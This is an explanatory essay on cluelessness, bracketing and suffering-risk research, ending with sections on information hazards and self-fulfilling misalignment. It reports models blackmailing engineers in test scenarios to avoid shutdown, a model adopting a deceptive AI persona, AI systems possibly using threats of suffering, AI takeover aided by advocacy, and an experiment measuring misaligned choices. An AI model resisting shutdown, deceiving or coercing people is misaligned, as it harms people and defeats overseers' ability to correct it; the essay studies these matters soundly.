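A defender of AI safety can argue that the ranges are too wide. DiGiovanni's model also treats the values of the four futures as independent, which he calls a simplification. If the same things would spoil a future run by humans and one run by AI systems, the two values would rise and fall together and the gap between them would vary less. That would remove some of the sign flips in the first row but not those in the other two, which come from changes in probability. DiGiovanni invites critics to build a more detailed model that allows comparisons. He rejects averaging the estimates,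 since any choice of weights would be as arbitrary as the numbers.

### The same steps for a suffering-risk project

DiGiovanni's other example is advocacy for the welfare of digital minds, which aims to reduce the suffering risk from indifference. He lists considerations on both sides without assigning numbers to them. Advocacy might prevent atrocities against artificial minds, and misaligned AI systems might cooperate more with people who treat them well. But public sympathy for AI systems might also weaken the measures that keep dangerous ones under control, or help such systems take over.

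Some invented figures show how whether advocacy helps or harms depends on these points. Suppose a human-run future that exploits digital minds would contain 100 units of suffering, and one that protects them would contain 10. Advocacy moves 1 percentage point of probability from exploitation to protection, which prevents 0.01 × 90, or 0.9 expected units. It also moves half a percentage point from protection to an AI takeover. If a takeover would contain 50 units of suffering, this second shift adds 0.005 × 40, or 0.2 units, and advocacy still prevents 0.7 overall. If a takeover would contain 300 units, the shift adds 1.45, and advocacy causes 0.55 more than it prevents. Advocacy does net harm if a takeover would contain more than 190 units.

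Advocacy could also have the opposite side effect. If better treatment makes misaligned systems more cooperative, advocacy might lower the chance of a takeover by half a percentage point. On the 300-unit estimate, the campaign would then prevent 2.35 units, which strongly favours it. An advocate therefore has to know both how bad a takeover would be and whether advocacy makes one more or less likely. The main effect might also fail to appear, for instance if a campaign provoked a backlash and hardened public indifference.

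A narrower project, of the kind the Center on Long-Term Risk prefers, would have smaller side effects but also a smaller intended effect, so it could still help or harm overall.

### Past surprises as evidence

DiGiovanni's evidence that people are missing many considerations comes largely from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Its members have repeatedly found considerations that seemed to change whether a project helps or harms. Faster technological progress looked good until people considered that it leaves less time to make AI safe. Preventing extinction looks bad to someone who cares only about suffering and expects the future to contain a lot of it, but some theories of cooperation with distant agents reverse that judgment. Persuading people to give up beef can lead them to eat many more small animals. DiGiovanni infers that there are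 probably more reversals to be found. Greaves and MacAskill had raised the same worry with the example of a medieval Christian who wanted to improve the far future and might have tried to spread the faith by force, without thinking of science.

In a public question session, one participant asked him for the clearest case he knew in which people were confident that something was good and then became confident that it was bad. The questioner doubted that the early warnings about AI qualified, since most of the people involved had been unsure from the start whether the warnings would help. By 2011 Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a hazard, and a writer had described the problem of small animals in 2007, so people had misjudged dangers they already knew about. The questioner added that the community's list of considerations had changed little since about 2016, mostly becoming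 more precise.

DiGiovanni answered that the test is whether the verdict "good in expectation" depended on arbitrary choices, not whether confidence in it was narrow. A switch from one very uncertain verdict to the opposite one is some evidence that it did. He offered the replacement of beef by smaller animals as perhaps the best example of a sharp reversal. He also argued that people who know of a danger only in general terms are still unaware in the sense that matters, because they haven't seen the particular way the harm would happen.

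That reply makes unawareness harder to refute, but it also makes it a more ordinary problem. If vague knowledge of a danger counts as unawareness, wider estimates and further research could reduce it. The list of reversals also has a sampling problem, because people remember the surprises and nobody has counted the projects that were still judged helpful, or still judged harmful, after twenty years of scrutiny. DiGiovanni himself suggests a useful study that would test forecasting methods both in fields where important new considerations turn up often and in fields where they rarely do.

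### Whether unknown effects cancel out, and whether guesses beat chance

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether unforeseen effects are good or bad is different from knowing that they balance, so we can't assume they add nothing to either side. Suppose an advocate for digital minds starts by treating the unknown effects as exactly balanced, then discovers that advocacy might help misaligned AI systems take over. That discovery is also evidence about what remains undiscovered. There may be more dangers of the same sort, or people may tend to find the dangers first, so that the remaining surprises are mostly good. It would be a coincidence if these updates cancelled exactly. A commenter objected that someone who has such information should simply use it. DiGiovanni answered that the information supports updates in several directions and that the overall update is unclear.

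His reply refutes the claim that unknown effects must cancel out, but it is weaker against someone who treats zero as a provisional estimate and expects to revise it. If asked which of two hidden piles of objects is heavier, most people would say that the piles' expected weights are equal, though they would be surprised to find that the piles weighed exactly the same. The remaining dispute is whether people who give that answer believe it or have no belief about how the weights compare.

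Another objection is that skilled forecasters beat chance on questions about wars and elections without a full model of the causes, so an informed guess about the far future should also be slightly better than chance. That is enough for an expected-value argument. In one of the 2026 essays on the argument, dice, geopolitics and the far future lie on a single scale of difficulty, with no point at which prediction suddenly becomes impossible. It adds that mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it.

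Mathematicians and forecasters, however, learn which of their hunches were right. Mathematicians earn a reputation for good guesses when later proofs confirm them. Nobody has checked a hunch about the total effects of an action on the far future, and DiGiovanni thinks such hunches may be shaped by things other than the truth, such as which considerations happened to come to mind. Forecasters with excellent records also disagree by several orders of magnitude about the risks from AI. This doesn't prove that their guesses are worthless, but it weakens the argument that skill at forecasting politics carries over to the distant future.

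### Objections to leaving options unranked

Economists and philosophers have long argued that people who refuse to rank options will lose money. Mogensen describes a case from the philosopher Adam Elga in which the evidence allows any probability of rain from 10 to 80 per cent. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains, and another pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Each bet has a positive expected value under some estimates and a negative one under others, so the maximality rule permits a person to decline each of them. Yet someone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Such arguments often take the form of a "money pump", in which a person makes a series of permissible swaps and ends up with something plainly worse than they started with.

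DiGiovanni replies that the money pump depends on an assumption called decision-tree separability, which requires a person to judge each choice without regard to options they have already taken or turned down. He finds this assumption much less plausible than his normative premise. A person who remembers the first bet can take the second without ranking the bets. The reply works for two bets on the weather, but it is less reassuring for a charity whose staff and donors change, because they may not know why it made its earlier choices.

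The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a different objection in 2010. In his example, a coin toss decides which of two incomparable prizes goes in which of two closed boxes, and a dollar is then added to the left-hand box. The left-hand box seems better, because each prize is equally likely to be in either box and only the left has the extra dollar. But the chooser knows that if they looked inside they would have no preference, since a dollar is too little to decide between the prizes. If people should defer to their better-informed selves, the chooser should have no preference now either. Anyone who accepts that some options are incomparable has to give up one of these two attractive lines of reasoning.

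DiGiovanni answers that principles of deference don't bear on which option has the better expected consequences, and so can't justify an impartial preference for either. This fits a little awkwardly with his own normative premise, that people should act on what they expect an idealised self to conclude. He can distinguish the two, since his premise concerns the idealised self's estimate of consequences and not its preferences. But the objection remains open, and he does not claim to have answered it in his original series.

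The newest objections come from an essay competition held in August 2026. According to PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026), the organisers offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. DiGiovanni, Mogensen and the researcher Jesse Clifton judged 76 essays and did not award that prize. Two of the judges were assessing criticism of their own work, so their decision is weak evidence that the argument stands. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists essays by Elliott Thornley, who won first place, and Magnus Vinding, on whom Ajantaival drew for his remarks on strategy.

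Thornley accepts imprecise expected values and shows that they can still rule out some options. Suppose there are two admissible estimates. Project A does 10 units of good under the first and 2 units of harm under the second. Project B does 2 units of harm under the first and 10 units of good under the second. Project C does 3 units of good under both. The maximality rule permits C because neither A nor B beats it under both estimates. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 4 under either estimate, which is better than C's 3. So a person can have an impartial reason to reject C, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong as stated.

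One judge replied that donors may be unable to identify such cases in practice, and that being best under a single estimate is weak support for a project that looks terrible under others. Thornley's method also does not solve the donor's main problem. It rules out options that are not best under any estimate, but it does not choose between a research grant and a hospice when each is best under some estimate.

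Vinding objects that the maximality rule is too abrupt. Even if a thousand estimates favour a project, a single dissenting one makes it incomparable with doing nothing. He proposes degrees of preference, measured in one version by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If doing nothing counts as exactly zero, a project with a range from −1 to 99 scores 0.98 against it, while one with a range from −50 to 51 scores about 0.01. This matches the common-sense view that the first project is much safer. A judge objected that nobody knows where the ranges end. If the bottom of the first range were −200 instead of −1, its score would fall to about −0.34. Vinding's measure is an improvement where evidence fixes the extremes fairly well, and there it could distinguish narrow projects from sweeping ones, but the extremes are in dispute for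 effects on the far future.

### Where the line falls

DiGiovanni argues that coarse understanding can prevent some comparisons without paralysing everyday decisions. Nobody has a complete list of the ways eating a sandwich could go wrong, but people understand sandwiches well and have eaten many of them safely, so every reasonable way of filling in the missing details gives the same verdict. He thinks we should suspend judgement when the verdict depends on arbitrary details, and that verdicts about the total good of the universe depend heavily on them.

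So it matters where the line falls. Buhler (2026) explores this in *The Train to Arbitraryland* with a story about a train whose stops are increasingly difficult decisions. The first is declining to press a button that is certain to destroy humanity. The next is stopping a hostile superintelligence that would very probably kill everyone. Later ones include preventing an American president from launching a nuclear first strike and persuading the American government to take the risks of nuclear weapons more seriously.

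New doubts appear along the way. For example, people who survived an attempt to destroy humanity might be more careful afterwards, so preventing the attempt could conceivably raise the risk later. This possibility is negligible at the second stop but harder to dismiss at the president's. Buhler's most sceptical character gets off well before any decision that real people face, but she can't say exactly where she should have. The story shows that judging by the impartial good does not always leave us clueless. It does not identify a real choice where we avoid cluelessness, and Buhler does not claim that it does.

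Work on suffering risks varies in how many steps separate an action from the outcome it is meant to prevent. Almost anyone who cares about suffering would stop a sadist who was about to take control of a superintelligent AI system and use it for torture. A fellowship for researchers who study bargaining between AI systems is many steps removed from any such outcome. Helping a company correct one plain error in how its model reasons about threats falls somewhere in between. The claim that nobody can tell whether such work helps or harms is easiest to doubt when there are few steps between the action and a clearly terrible outcome.

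### Present relief and the option of waiting

If all consequences count, the argument applies equally to present relief. Nobody can say how a hospice's morphine or a cage-free campaign will affect population, politics or the chance of a catastrophe. Mogensen's comparison concerned malaria nets, one of the best-studied forms of aid. Donors who move money from suffering-risk research to a hospice because nobody knows whether the research helps or harms cannot give the same reason for thinking the hospice is better overall. They need a further reason to set the unknown effects aside.

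Waiting doesn't avoid the problem either. Greaves and MacAskill recommend that a donor who is unsure what would help save money or fund research on the question. DiGiovanni replies that, after learning more, the donor might find a project that is certainly better than doing nothing but not certainly better than what they would otherwise have done. Saving can also have side effects, such as encouraging others to delay urgent help.

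He argues that if we cannot tell whether someone else's project will do more good than harm, we also cannot tell whether stopping it will, because stopping it might prevent something very good. The argument therefore gives no more support to closing down suffering-risk research than to funding it.

DiGiovanni works on suffering risks himself, which is consistent with his argument because the argument removes only one kind of reason for doing such work. He contrasts people who believe they have weighed all the consequences of their work on AI risk with people who admit they have no idea whether an idealised self would favour it, and who carry on because nobody has offered them anything better. Both groups do the same work, but he expects the second to change course more readily when something better comes along.

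## The case for relieving suffering whose relief can be seen

Donors who fund hospices or hen welfare campaigns usually say they want to help someone in particular, such as a dying patient or a flock on a named farm. They also say they want to find out quickly if the help isn't working and to know what happened to their money.

When relief can be seen, people can notice failures and respond to them. A patient who gets too little morphine can say so within hours, and the nurse can raise the dose. A charity that promised to free 100,000 hens and freed 30,000 has to explain the shortfall to its donors, who can take their money elsewhere. Donors can hold a suffering-risk organisation to account for its budget and the papers it promised, but not for the suffering it hoped to prevent. If they suspect it is doing harm, they have no figure to support the suspicion.

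This accountability covers only the effects that somebody measures, and charities have a reason to prefer whatever is easiest to count. Hens can't complain as patients can, so an animal charity answers to auditors and donors who have to guess what matters to hens. Accountability works best when the measurement is close to what the donor cares about, as when a patient reports her own pain.

Many of these donors accept that most of the suffering anyone could affect lies in the future, but doubt that people can reason about it well enough to change it on purpose. Funding a hospice also has unknown long-run effects, so being able to see the relief it brings can't by itself justify preferring it. The donor also needs a principled reason to set those effects aside.

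### Deciding on the effects one can assess

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to give such a reason. All four authors, including DiGiovanni, did at least part of their work on it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that works on suffering risks, although the argument supports funding something else.

Bracketing means deciding based on the effects one can assess and setting aside those about which one is clueless. On this view, ignorance about remote consequences shouldn't cancel a clear reason to help someone. Kollin and colleagues offer bracketing as a view of what a person ought to do when nobody can compare the total good their options would do, not as a rule of thumb for doing the most good.

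They also explain why discounting the future would not achieve the same thing. Future suffering matters as much as present suffering, and people can be more clueless about an earlier effect than about a later one, so time is the wrong dividing line.

The theory uses a list of "locations of value", the places where good or harm can occur, which might be people, episodes in their lives or regions of space and time. It also uses Mogensen's set of admissible estimates, which the donor now applies to one location, or one group of locations, at a time. An option is clearly better for that location or group only if it is worse on none of the estimates and better on at least one.

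Kollin and colleagues apply this to Mogensen's choice between malaria nets and a wish for a sick child. They use three locations: the child the nets would save, the child who would get the wish, and everyone who lives later. The nets are worth 10 to the first child, and the wish is worth 1 to the second. The future is worth 50 if resources last and −100 if they run out. If the donor pays for the wish, the chance of resources running out is 30 per cent. If the donor pays for nets, which may enlarge the population, that chance could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent.

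The wish then has a total expected value of 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100, or 6. The total for the nets ranges from −60 to 15, depending on the estimate, so the totals don't rank the two. Only the third location prevents a ranking, and a donor who brackets it out compares 10 for the nets with 1 for the wish and buys the nets.

### Two versions that can disagree

There are two ways to set locations aside. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor checks each location separately, discards the unclear ones and adds up the rest. In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups of locations for which the combined comparison is clear, and prefers an option if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one.

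Both versions favour the nets. They differ on another case from Kollin and colleagues, adapted here as a choice between two grants to three villages. A drought is coming, and nobody has any idea whether it will hit the north or the south.

| Grant and drought | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A, northern drought | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Grant A, southern drought | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
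| Grant B, northern drought | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Grant B, southern drought | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

For village 2, grant A is better if the drought is northern and grant B is better if it is southern. For village 3 it is the other way round. A bottom-up donor sets both villages aside, sees that village 1 does slightly better under A, and chooses A. But B does more good in total whichever drought arrives. A top-down donor compares the totals for all three villages, sees that B is clearly better, and chooses B without setting any village aside.

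Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason, and the case is close to decisive for anyone who cares about totals. The bottom-up version still has defenders. *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett's (2026) announcement of the winners of the August essay competition on cluelessness, lists a person-centred defence of it among the joint second-place entries. Someone who thinks we owe help to each person separately, and that nobody experiences a total, may not mind a smaller total.

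Top-down bracketing also gives odd results. If a fourth village, like the first, gains 1 from grant A, then villages 1 and 2 taken alone favour A, and so do villages 3 and 4, but the four together favour B by 20 to 12. Two regional offices, each responsible for one of these pairs, would both choose A, although head office should choose B. Kollin and colleagues accept this, because the case for B appears only when someone considers villages 2 and 3 together.

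The top-down version can also fail to give an answer. If a project certainly helps one group and certainly harms another, and nobody can say which effect is larger, the largest groups with a clear effect support opposite conclusions. This could happen with an animal welfare reform that helped farmed animals and harmed wild ones.

### Humane fish slaughter

*Challenges in Aquatic Animal Stunning* reports that sea bass and sea bream killed on ice stay conscious for 5 to 40 minutes. A charity might press companies to stun fish first, with an electric current or a blow to the head.

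If slaughter seems humane, people may become complacent about exploiting other creatures, and that attitude might one day extend to vast numbers of artificial minds. But a campaign for fish could equally get people used to caring about unfamiliar beings. The donor has no sound way to weigh these possibilities and no reason to think they balance exactly. A donor who brackets these effects sets aside the future minds and decides based on the effects on the fish.

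The other worry is botched stunning, which the donor can't set aside because it affects the same fish the campaign is meant to help. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warns that a fish can lie still under an electric current and still feel pain. The best test of whether it can feel anything is to measure how its brain responds to what it sees. The World Organisation for Animal Health's review of the science, WOAH (2026), treats botched stunning as a hazard whose likelihood assessors need to judge for each method. Faunalytics' *Killing Farmed Fishes Humanely Remains An Unsolved Problem* reports that no method has proved reliable under commercial conditions.

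Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary slaughter causes 20 minutes of severe pain, a successful stun prevents all of it, and a failed stun adds 10 minutes. If the evidence allows a success rate from 50 to 95 per cent, the campaign spares each fish between 5 and 18.5 minutes of pain on average. The campaign passes because every estimate in that range is positive.

If a failed stun adds 40 minutes, the campaign still spares each fish 17 minutes on average at a success rate of 95 per cent, but adds 10 at 50 per cent. The effect on the fish is now unclear too, so the donor has to bracket them out and has no remaining reason to support the campaign. The real figures are uncertain. Rethink Priorities' *Prospective cost-effectiveness of farmed fish stunning corporate commitments in Europe* reports a lack of evidence on how long and how intensely fish suffer in ordinary slaughter, and on how much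 of that suffering stunning would prevent.

So relieving present suffering has to pass the same test as anything else, and may fail it despite being near in time. The fish example also weakens the argument from visibility, since the motionless fish an auditor sees in a tank may be in pain. But a donor could narrow the range by paying for brain measurements in working slaughterhouses, whereas no comparable study could settle the worry about complacency.

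### Whether bracketing breaks sound principles of choice

The philosopher Brian Hedden has criticised principles of this kind. Suppose one of two options is clearly better for one person, but the options are incomparable for another. Hedden argues that the second person's reasons don't balance, so there is no tie for the first person's benefit to break. The earlier example of the open letter on pausing AI relies on the same idea.

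Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes every reason must be weighed, which is the point in dispute. In the bottom-up version, a person for whom the comparison is unclear supplies no reason for either option. This reply defends bracketing against the charge of incoherence but gives no reason to accept it. To support accepting it, they rely mainly on its fit with common sense in cases like the nets. The intuition is strong when a child's life is at stake, but many people would hesitate to ignore the whole future to grant a wish, although the theory treats the cases alike.

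A second problem is that bracketing can rank options in a circle. Take three grants that affect two people. The first person gets 2 from grant A, 1 from B and 0 from C. What the second person gets depends on an event whose probability is completely unknown. If it happens, they get 2 from A, 20 from B and 10 from C. If it doesn't, they get 10 from A, 2 from B and 20 from C.

A beats B, because the second person's comparison is unclear and the first person does better under A. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because C is better for the second person by at least 8, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2. The ranking is circular because the donor sets aside different people in different comparisons.

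If we may choose only an option that no other option beats, we can choose none of the three grants. Kollin and colleagues use a looser rule, which permits all three but still excludes a slightly worse version of any of them.

Repeated choices are harder. Suppose a donor holds A and can either swap it now for a slightly worse version or wait to be offered B and then C. The donor prefers the worse version of A to B, B to C, and C to A. They foresee that if they wait and refuse B, they will swap A for C, so they would take B. Since they prefer the worse version of A to B, they accept it at once, although they could have kept A by refusing every swap.

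To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first exclude any plan that is worse than another workable plan when the donor counts every effect. This removes the worse version of A, because C is better in total. The donor must then choose B, even though bracketing ranks the worse version of A above B in a direct comparison.

The authors are not confident that this is the right way to extend their theory. They suspect it will mishandle cases where the donor could gather information that would clarify an unclear effect. This is a serious gap in a theory meant to guide charitable giving, because donors choose year after year, and someone who always sets aside the effects they can't assess may never pay to learn about them.

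### How to group the effects

The result can also depend on how the donor groups the effects. Suppose a farm reform is worth 3 to the animals and −2 to the workers, and might change the far future by anything from −10 to +10. If the donor treats the animals, the workers and the far future as three separate locations, they bracket out the far future and support the reform because the other two effects sum to +1.

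Another donor has the same facts but divides the world into farm animals and everyone else. The workers' loss is now grouped with the unclear effects on the future, so this donor leaves it out and counts the reform as a net gain of 3. A third donor, also with the same facts, divides the world into farm workers and everyone else. This donor leaves out the animals' gain instead and counts the reform as a net loss of 2.

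Bracketing therefore needs a reason to prefer one way of dividing up the world. Dividing it by people, or by sentient beings generally, is the natural choice, since they are the ones who can suffer. But almost any action changes who will be born. One large group of happy people will exist only if the donor gives to the hospice, and another only if the donor doesn't. The first group's interests favor giving and the second's favor not giving, so bracketing gives no answer.

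Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better. A given region in the next century might contain a happy person whichever option the donor chooses, and nobody can say which option is better there, so the donor can set that region aside and consider the clear effects on the present. But a region has no welfare of its own, so it is hard to see why the boundaries between regions should decide whom we help. Bracketing by region therefore lacks a moral rationale, although it gives guidance where the division that makes moral sense gives little. This objection weakens bracketing's support for present relief more than any other.

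### Whether "near-term" is a convenient boundary

The definition of bracketing doesn't mention time, so a donor who ignores everything after the next ten years is using a different rule. Kollin and colleagues say only that bracketing tends to favour present causes because people are generally more clueless about long-term effects than about immediate ones.

The distinction matters for AI because some people expect a catastrophe soon. If AI might kill the children who sleep under the nets, then work to prevent this could benefit people alive today, and a donor couldn't dismiss it as concerned with the remote future. A defender of bracketing can still ask whether a particular project would lower the risk, and whether it would help people alive now more cheaply than the alternatives. Kollin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Simon Friederich for examples of how projects to prevent catastrophe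 might backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon.

The boundary between effects donors can assess and those they can't also depends on what researchers have chosen to study. One essay in the 2026 competition gives the example of crabs and lobsters. Scientists have studied live boiling and ways to stun the animals, but have done much less research on storage and transport. A donor who brackets out every unclear effect would ignore suffering in transport just because few people had studied it. The essay proposes that donors first ask why an effect is unclear, and bracket it only if reasonable investigation has failed to clarify it. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much investigation is reasonable for a field as small as suffering-risk research.

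### Bracketing whole moral views

Another proposal applies the method to moral views instead of beneficiaries. It starts from the case of kicking a puppy, which might shock a bystander who works on AI safety into working harder. That extra work might make a catastrophe more or less likely. Someone who counts all consequences and is clueless about the effect on catastrophe can't say that kicking the puppy is wrong.

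Most people give some weight to other moral views, such as following one's conscience, but averaging the views doesn't settle whether the kick is wrong. Suppose a person gives 90 per cent of the weight to the clueless view, which puts the effect of the kick anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000, and 10 per cent to views that score it at −1. The average runs from about −900 to +900, so the person still has no verdict. If they instead look for the largest set of views that together give a clear verdict, they exclude the clueless view, and the remaining views forbid the kick.

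This works well for puppies but less well for the donor's choice. Suppose a donor gives 79 per cent of the weight to the clueless view, 20 per cent to the ordinary kind of bracketing, and 1 per cent to a view that relies on best guesses. Ordinary bracketing credits a hospice with preventing 5,000 days of pain, while the best-guess view credits a research grant with preventing a million. Without the clueless view, the weighted totals are about 1,000 days for the hospice and 10,000 for the grant. The donor wanted to avoid paralysis but ends up funding research because of a view they gave only 1 per cent of the weight.

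A supporter of the proposal who favours present relief replies that the two figures should not be compared on one scale, because best guesses about the far future rest on much weaker reasons than the case for bracketing does. That may be right, but the method doesn't establish it, and another donor could use the same method and fund the research. The grouping problem also applies here, since splitting one moral view into two can change which options are permissible.

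The proposal suggests a distinction between choices that take away from present relief and choices that don't. Bracketing might imply that someone should not spend a career on the long-term future when that career could have relieved present suffering. But suppose a friend at an AI company needs quick advice on a safety decision, and giving it takes nothing away from present relief. The advice could then be based on views that give weight to the long term.

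### Bracketing by future people's claims

A competition essay from August 2026 draws a different line, between a being's interest in how its life goes, which gives it a claim on us, and the value of bringing that being into existence, which does not. On this view, no number of extra happy lives can outweigh a claim. Future people have full claims because someone will exist who could suffer, even if our choices affect who that is.

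The essay's main example compares a climate policy that cuts emissions sharply with one that lets them rise and spends the savings on creating new minds with good lives. A donor who adds up total welfare has to estimate the value of those minds and may be clueless about it. On the claims view, the donor can leave them out. There is still a duty not to impose foreseeable catastrophic harm on whoever will be alive, and scientists understand how warming causes such harm. Preventing a catastrophe could then take priority over present relief, the opposite of what Kollin and colleagues expect from bracketing.

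This boundary is harder to criticize as convenient, because it rests on a theory of what we owe people and would stay the same even if our forecasts were perfect. Its author admits that it also has drawbacks. One is that it implies nobody would be wronged if everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity ended painlessly.

The essay's implications for suffering risks are mixed. Its boundary excludes the good lives that the future might contain, but not the victims of a suffering catastrophe, who would have the strongest possible claims. Because those victims still count, so does uncertainty about how much they would suffer and whether a project would help them. The duty applies only to harms whose mechanism we understand, and a supporter of an AI project would still have to show that the project lowers the risk. It is also a duty not to impose harm, so it applies most directly to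 those who would cause the harm, rather than to a donor who declines to fund research on threats between AI systems.

### Whether suffering-risk work could pass the test

In the earlier example, a donor chooses between a research grant that might prevent or cause a million days of severe pain and a hospice that prevents 5,000. The donor leaves the possible victims of the catastrophe out of the comparison, counts the patients, and funds the hospice. For the donor to choose the grant instead, its supporters would have to narrow the range of its possible effects.

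Suppose they succeeded, and every reasonable estimate put the days prevented by the grant between 100,000 and a million. The grant would then be better than doing nothing, even without bracketing. But it might still be a worse choice than the hospice, because the hospice also affects the far future in unknown ways. If those effects ranged from a million days prevented to a million caused, the grant could be anywhere from 900,000 days worse for future beings than the hospice to 2 million better. The donor would have to set those beings aside again and choose based on the patients.

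The hospice would win partly because its own long-run effects are unclear, which seems a poor reason to choose it. If those effects could be no larger than 50,000 days either way, the grant would be at least 45,000 days better even after subtracting the patients' pain, and the top-down donor would choose the grant. So under bracketing, the case for suffering-risk work depends on how much ordinary charity changes the future, as well as on the research itself.

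A project on AI suffering risks could also meet this standard through its effects on people alive now. A donor could compare the benefit to them of keeping a cruel person out of power with the benefit of a hospice. But the donor would have to leave out the project's effect on the catastrophe that made the work seem so important, unless that effect were clear as well. Bargaining research might help some present users of a current model by correcting an error in how it reasons about threats, but probably not as much as morphine helps dying patients.

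## Does talking about suffering risks spread dangerous ideas?

To narrow down a research grant's possible effects, its supporters have to examine how it could backfire. Publication is a good place to start because the field mostly produces text. A paper explaining how an AI system could use suffering as a threat might help people prevent such threats, or it might give someone the idea of making one.

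Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an "information hazard" in a 2011 paper. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* quotes his definition of it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A paper can carry such a risk and still do more good than harm. Bostrom also described a narrower danger, the attention hazard, which exists even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and repeated discussion of one makes it easier to pick. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, for example, an attacker may conclude that viruses are worth investigating.

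Althaus and Gloor published the basic suffering-risk scenarios in 2016, so the main hazard in discussing them now is drawing more attention to them. People who want to extort or hurt others might use the ideas, AI systems might learn them from their training text, and careless newcomers might join the field and do damage while trying to help.

### Whether an extortionist needs the idea

Defenders of open discussion argue that anyone willing to threaten people has easier and more effective ways to do it than threatening to torture simulated minds. They add that a superintelligent AI would think of the tactic without help, and that open discussion attracts capable people who might solve the problem.

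Most people alive today are easier to coerce with ordinary threats than with threats to create suffering in artificial minds. Someone who told a president that they would torture 10^50 simulated beings would be ignored, whereas a threat to the president's family or re-election might work. But the scenarios that worry researchers involve other targets, such as an AI system bargaining for a compassionate civilisation, which might care a great deal about artificial minds and would have no family to threaten. If computing were cheap, mistreating such minds might also take fewer resources than attacking a well-defended rival. Sadists are a separate problem, because they want the suffering itself and have no reason to prefer an easier threat.

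The point about superintelligence is convincing when it comes to what an AI would know. Religions have threatened people with eternal torment for thousands of years, and drug cartels torture their enemies' relatives. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet includes many examples of such threats. But most people know how blackmail works and never try it. The worry is that reading about threats could make an AI system more inclined to use them, even if the system is far short of superintelligence.

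### Careless newcomers

Publishing work on suffering risks may attract people who can help, but it might also attract people who post vivid new scenarios to get attention, or who build a demonstration of an AI system making threats and put it online. There is little evidence on how often this happens, but the field is so small that a few such people could change its character.

The danger grows with the number of people who can act alone. Suppose ten people independently consider publishing a harmful idea, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With thirty people it is nearly 80 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the person who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone. The usual remedy is a norm of consulting several colleagues before publishing and waiting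 for broad agreement. That norm is easier to teach in a field that trains its newcomers, as the Center on Long-Term Risk does through its summer fellowship, than in one that people join by reading forums.

Newcomers also find mistakes that the existing researchers have missed, so keeping them out has a cost too.

### How text about AI might shape an AI system

Researchers use the term self-fulfilling misalignment for the possibility that stories and papers about AI systems behaving badly make language models behave badly. Fiction could have this effect as easily as research, so the danger extends beyond Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information.

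One suggestive case comes from Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, quoted by the developer Simon Willison. An early version sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research. Anthropic thought this was probably because the model had trained on published transcripts of those experiments. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the company had to take further measures to remove the behaviour.

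In a second case, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Anthropic said it believed the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). That is the company's belief about its own model, and neither case includes a comparison with a model that hadn't read the text.

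Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who studies the question, told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He noticed that models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, they may have been correct, or researchers may be finding only what they look for. Telling these explanations apart requires a controlled experiment.

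### The first controlled experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, the team removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed other intelligent machines negatively, about 9 per cent of the total. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of their training data. In these documents, an AI system faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either badly (misalignment stories) or well (alignment stories).

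The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had based 2,671 on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and written the invented documents to match those questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they showed whether the effect spread to new situations.

Finally, the models went through post-training, which teaches a model to act as an assistant. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. The last two columns are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

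| Training text | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| AI text filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misalignment stories throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misalignment stories in the last 9% of training only | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
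| Misalignment stories in the last 1% of training only | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Alignment stories throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Before post-training, the results support the worry. The model trained on little text about AI chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Adding misalignment stories throughout training made that choice more common on the article questions but not on the textbook questions, so the added harm appeared only in situations like those in the stories. Alignment stories had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

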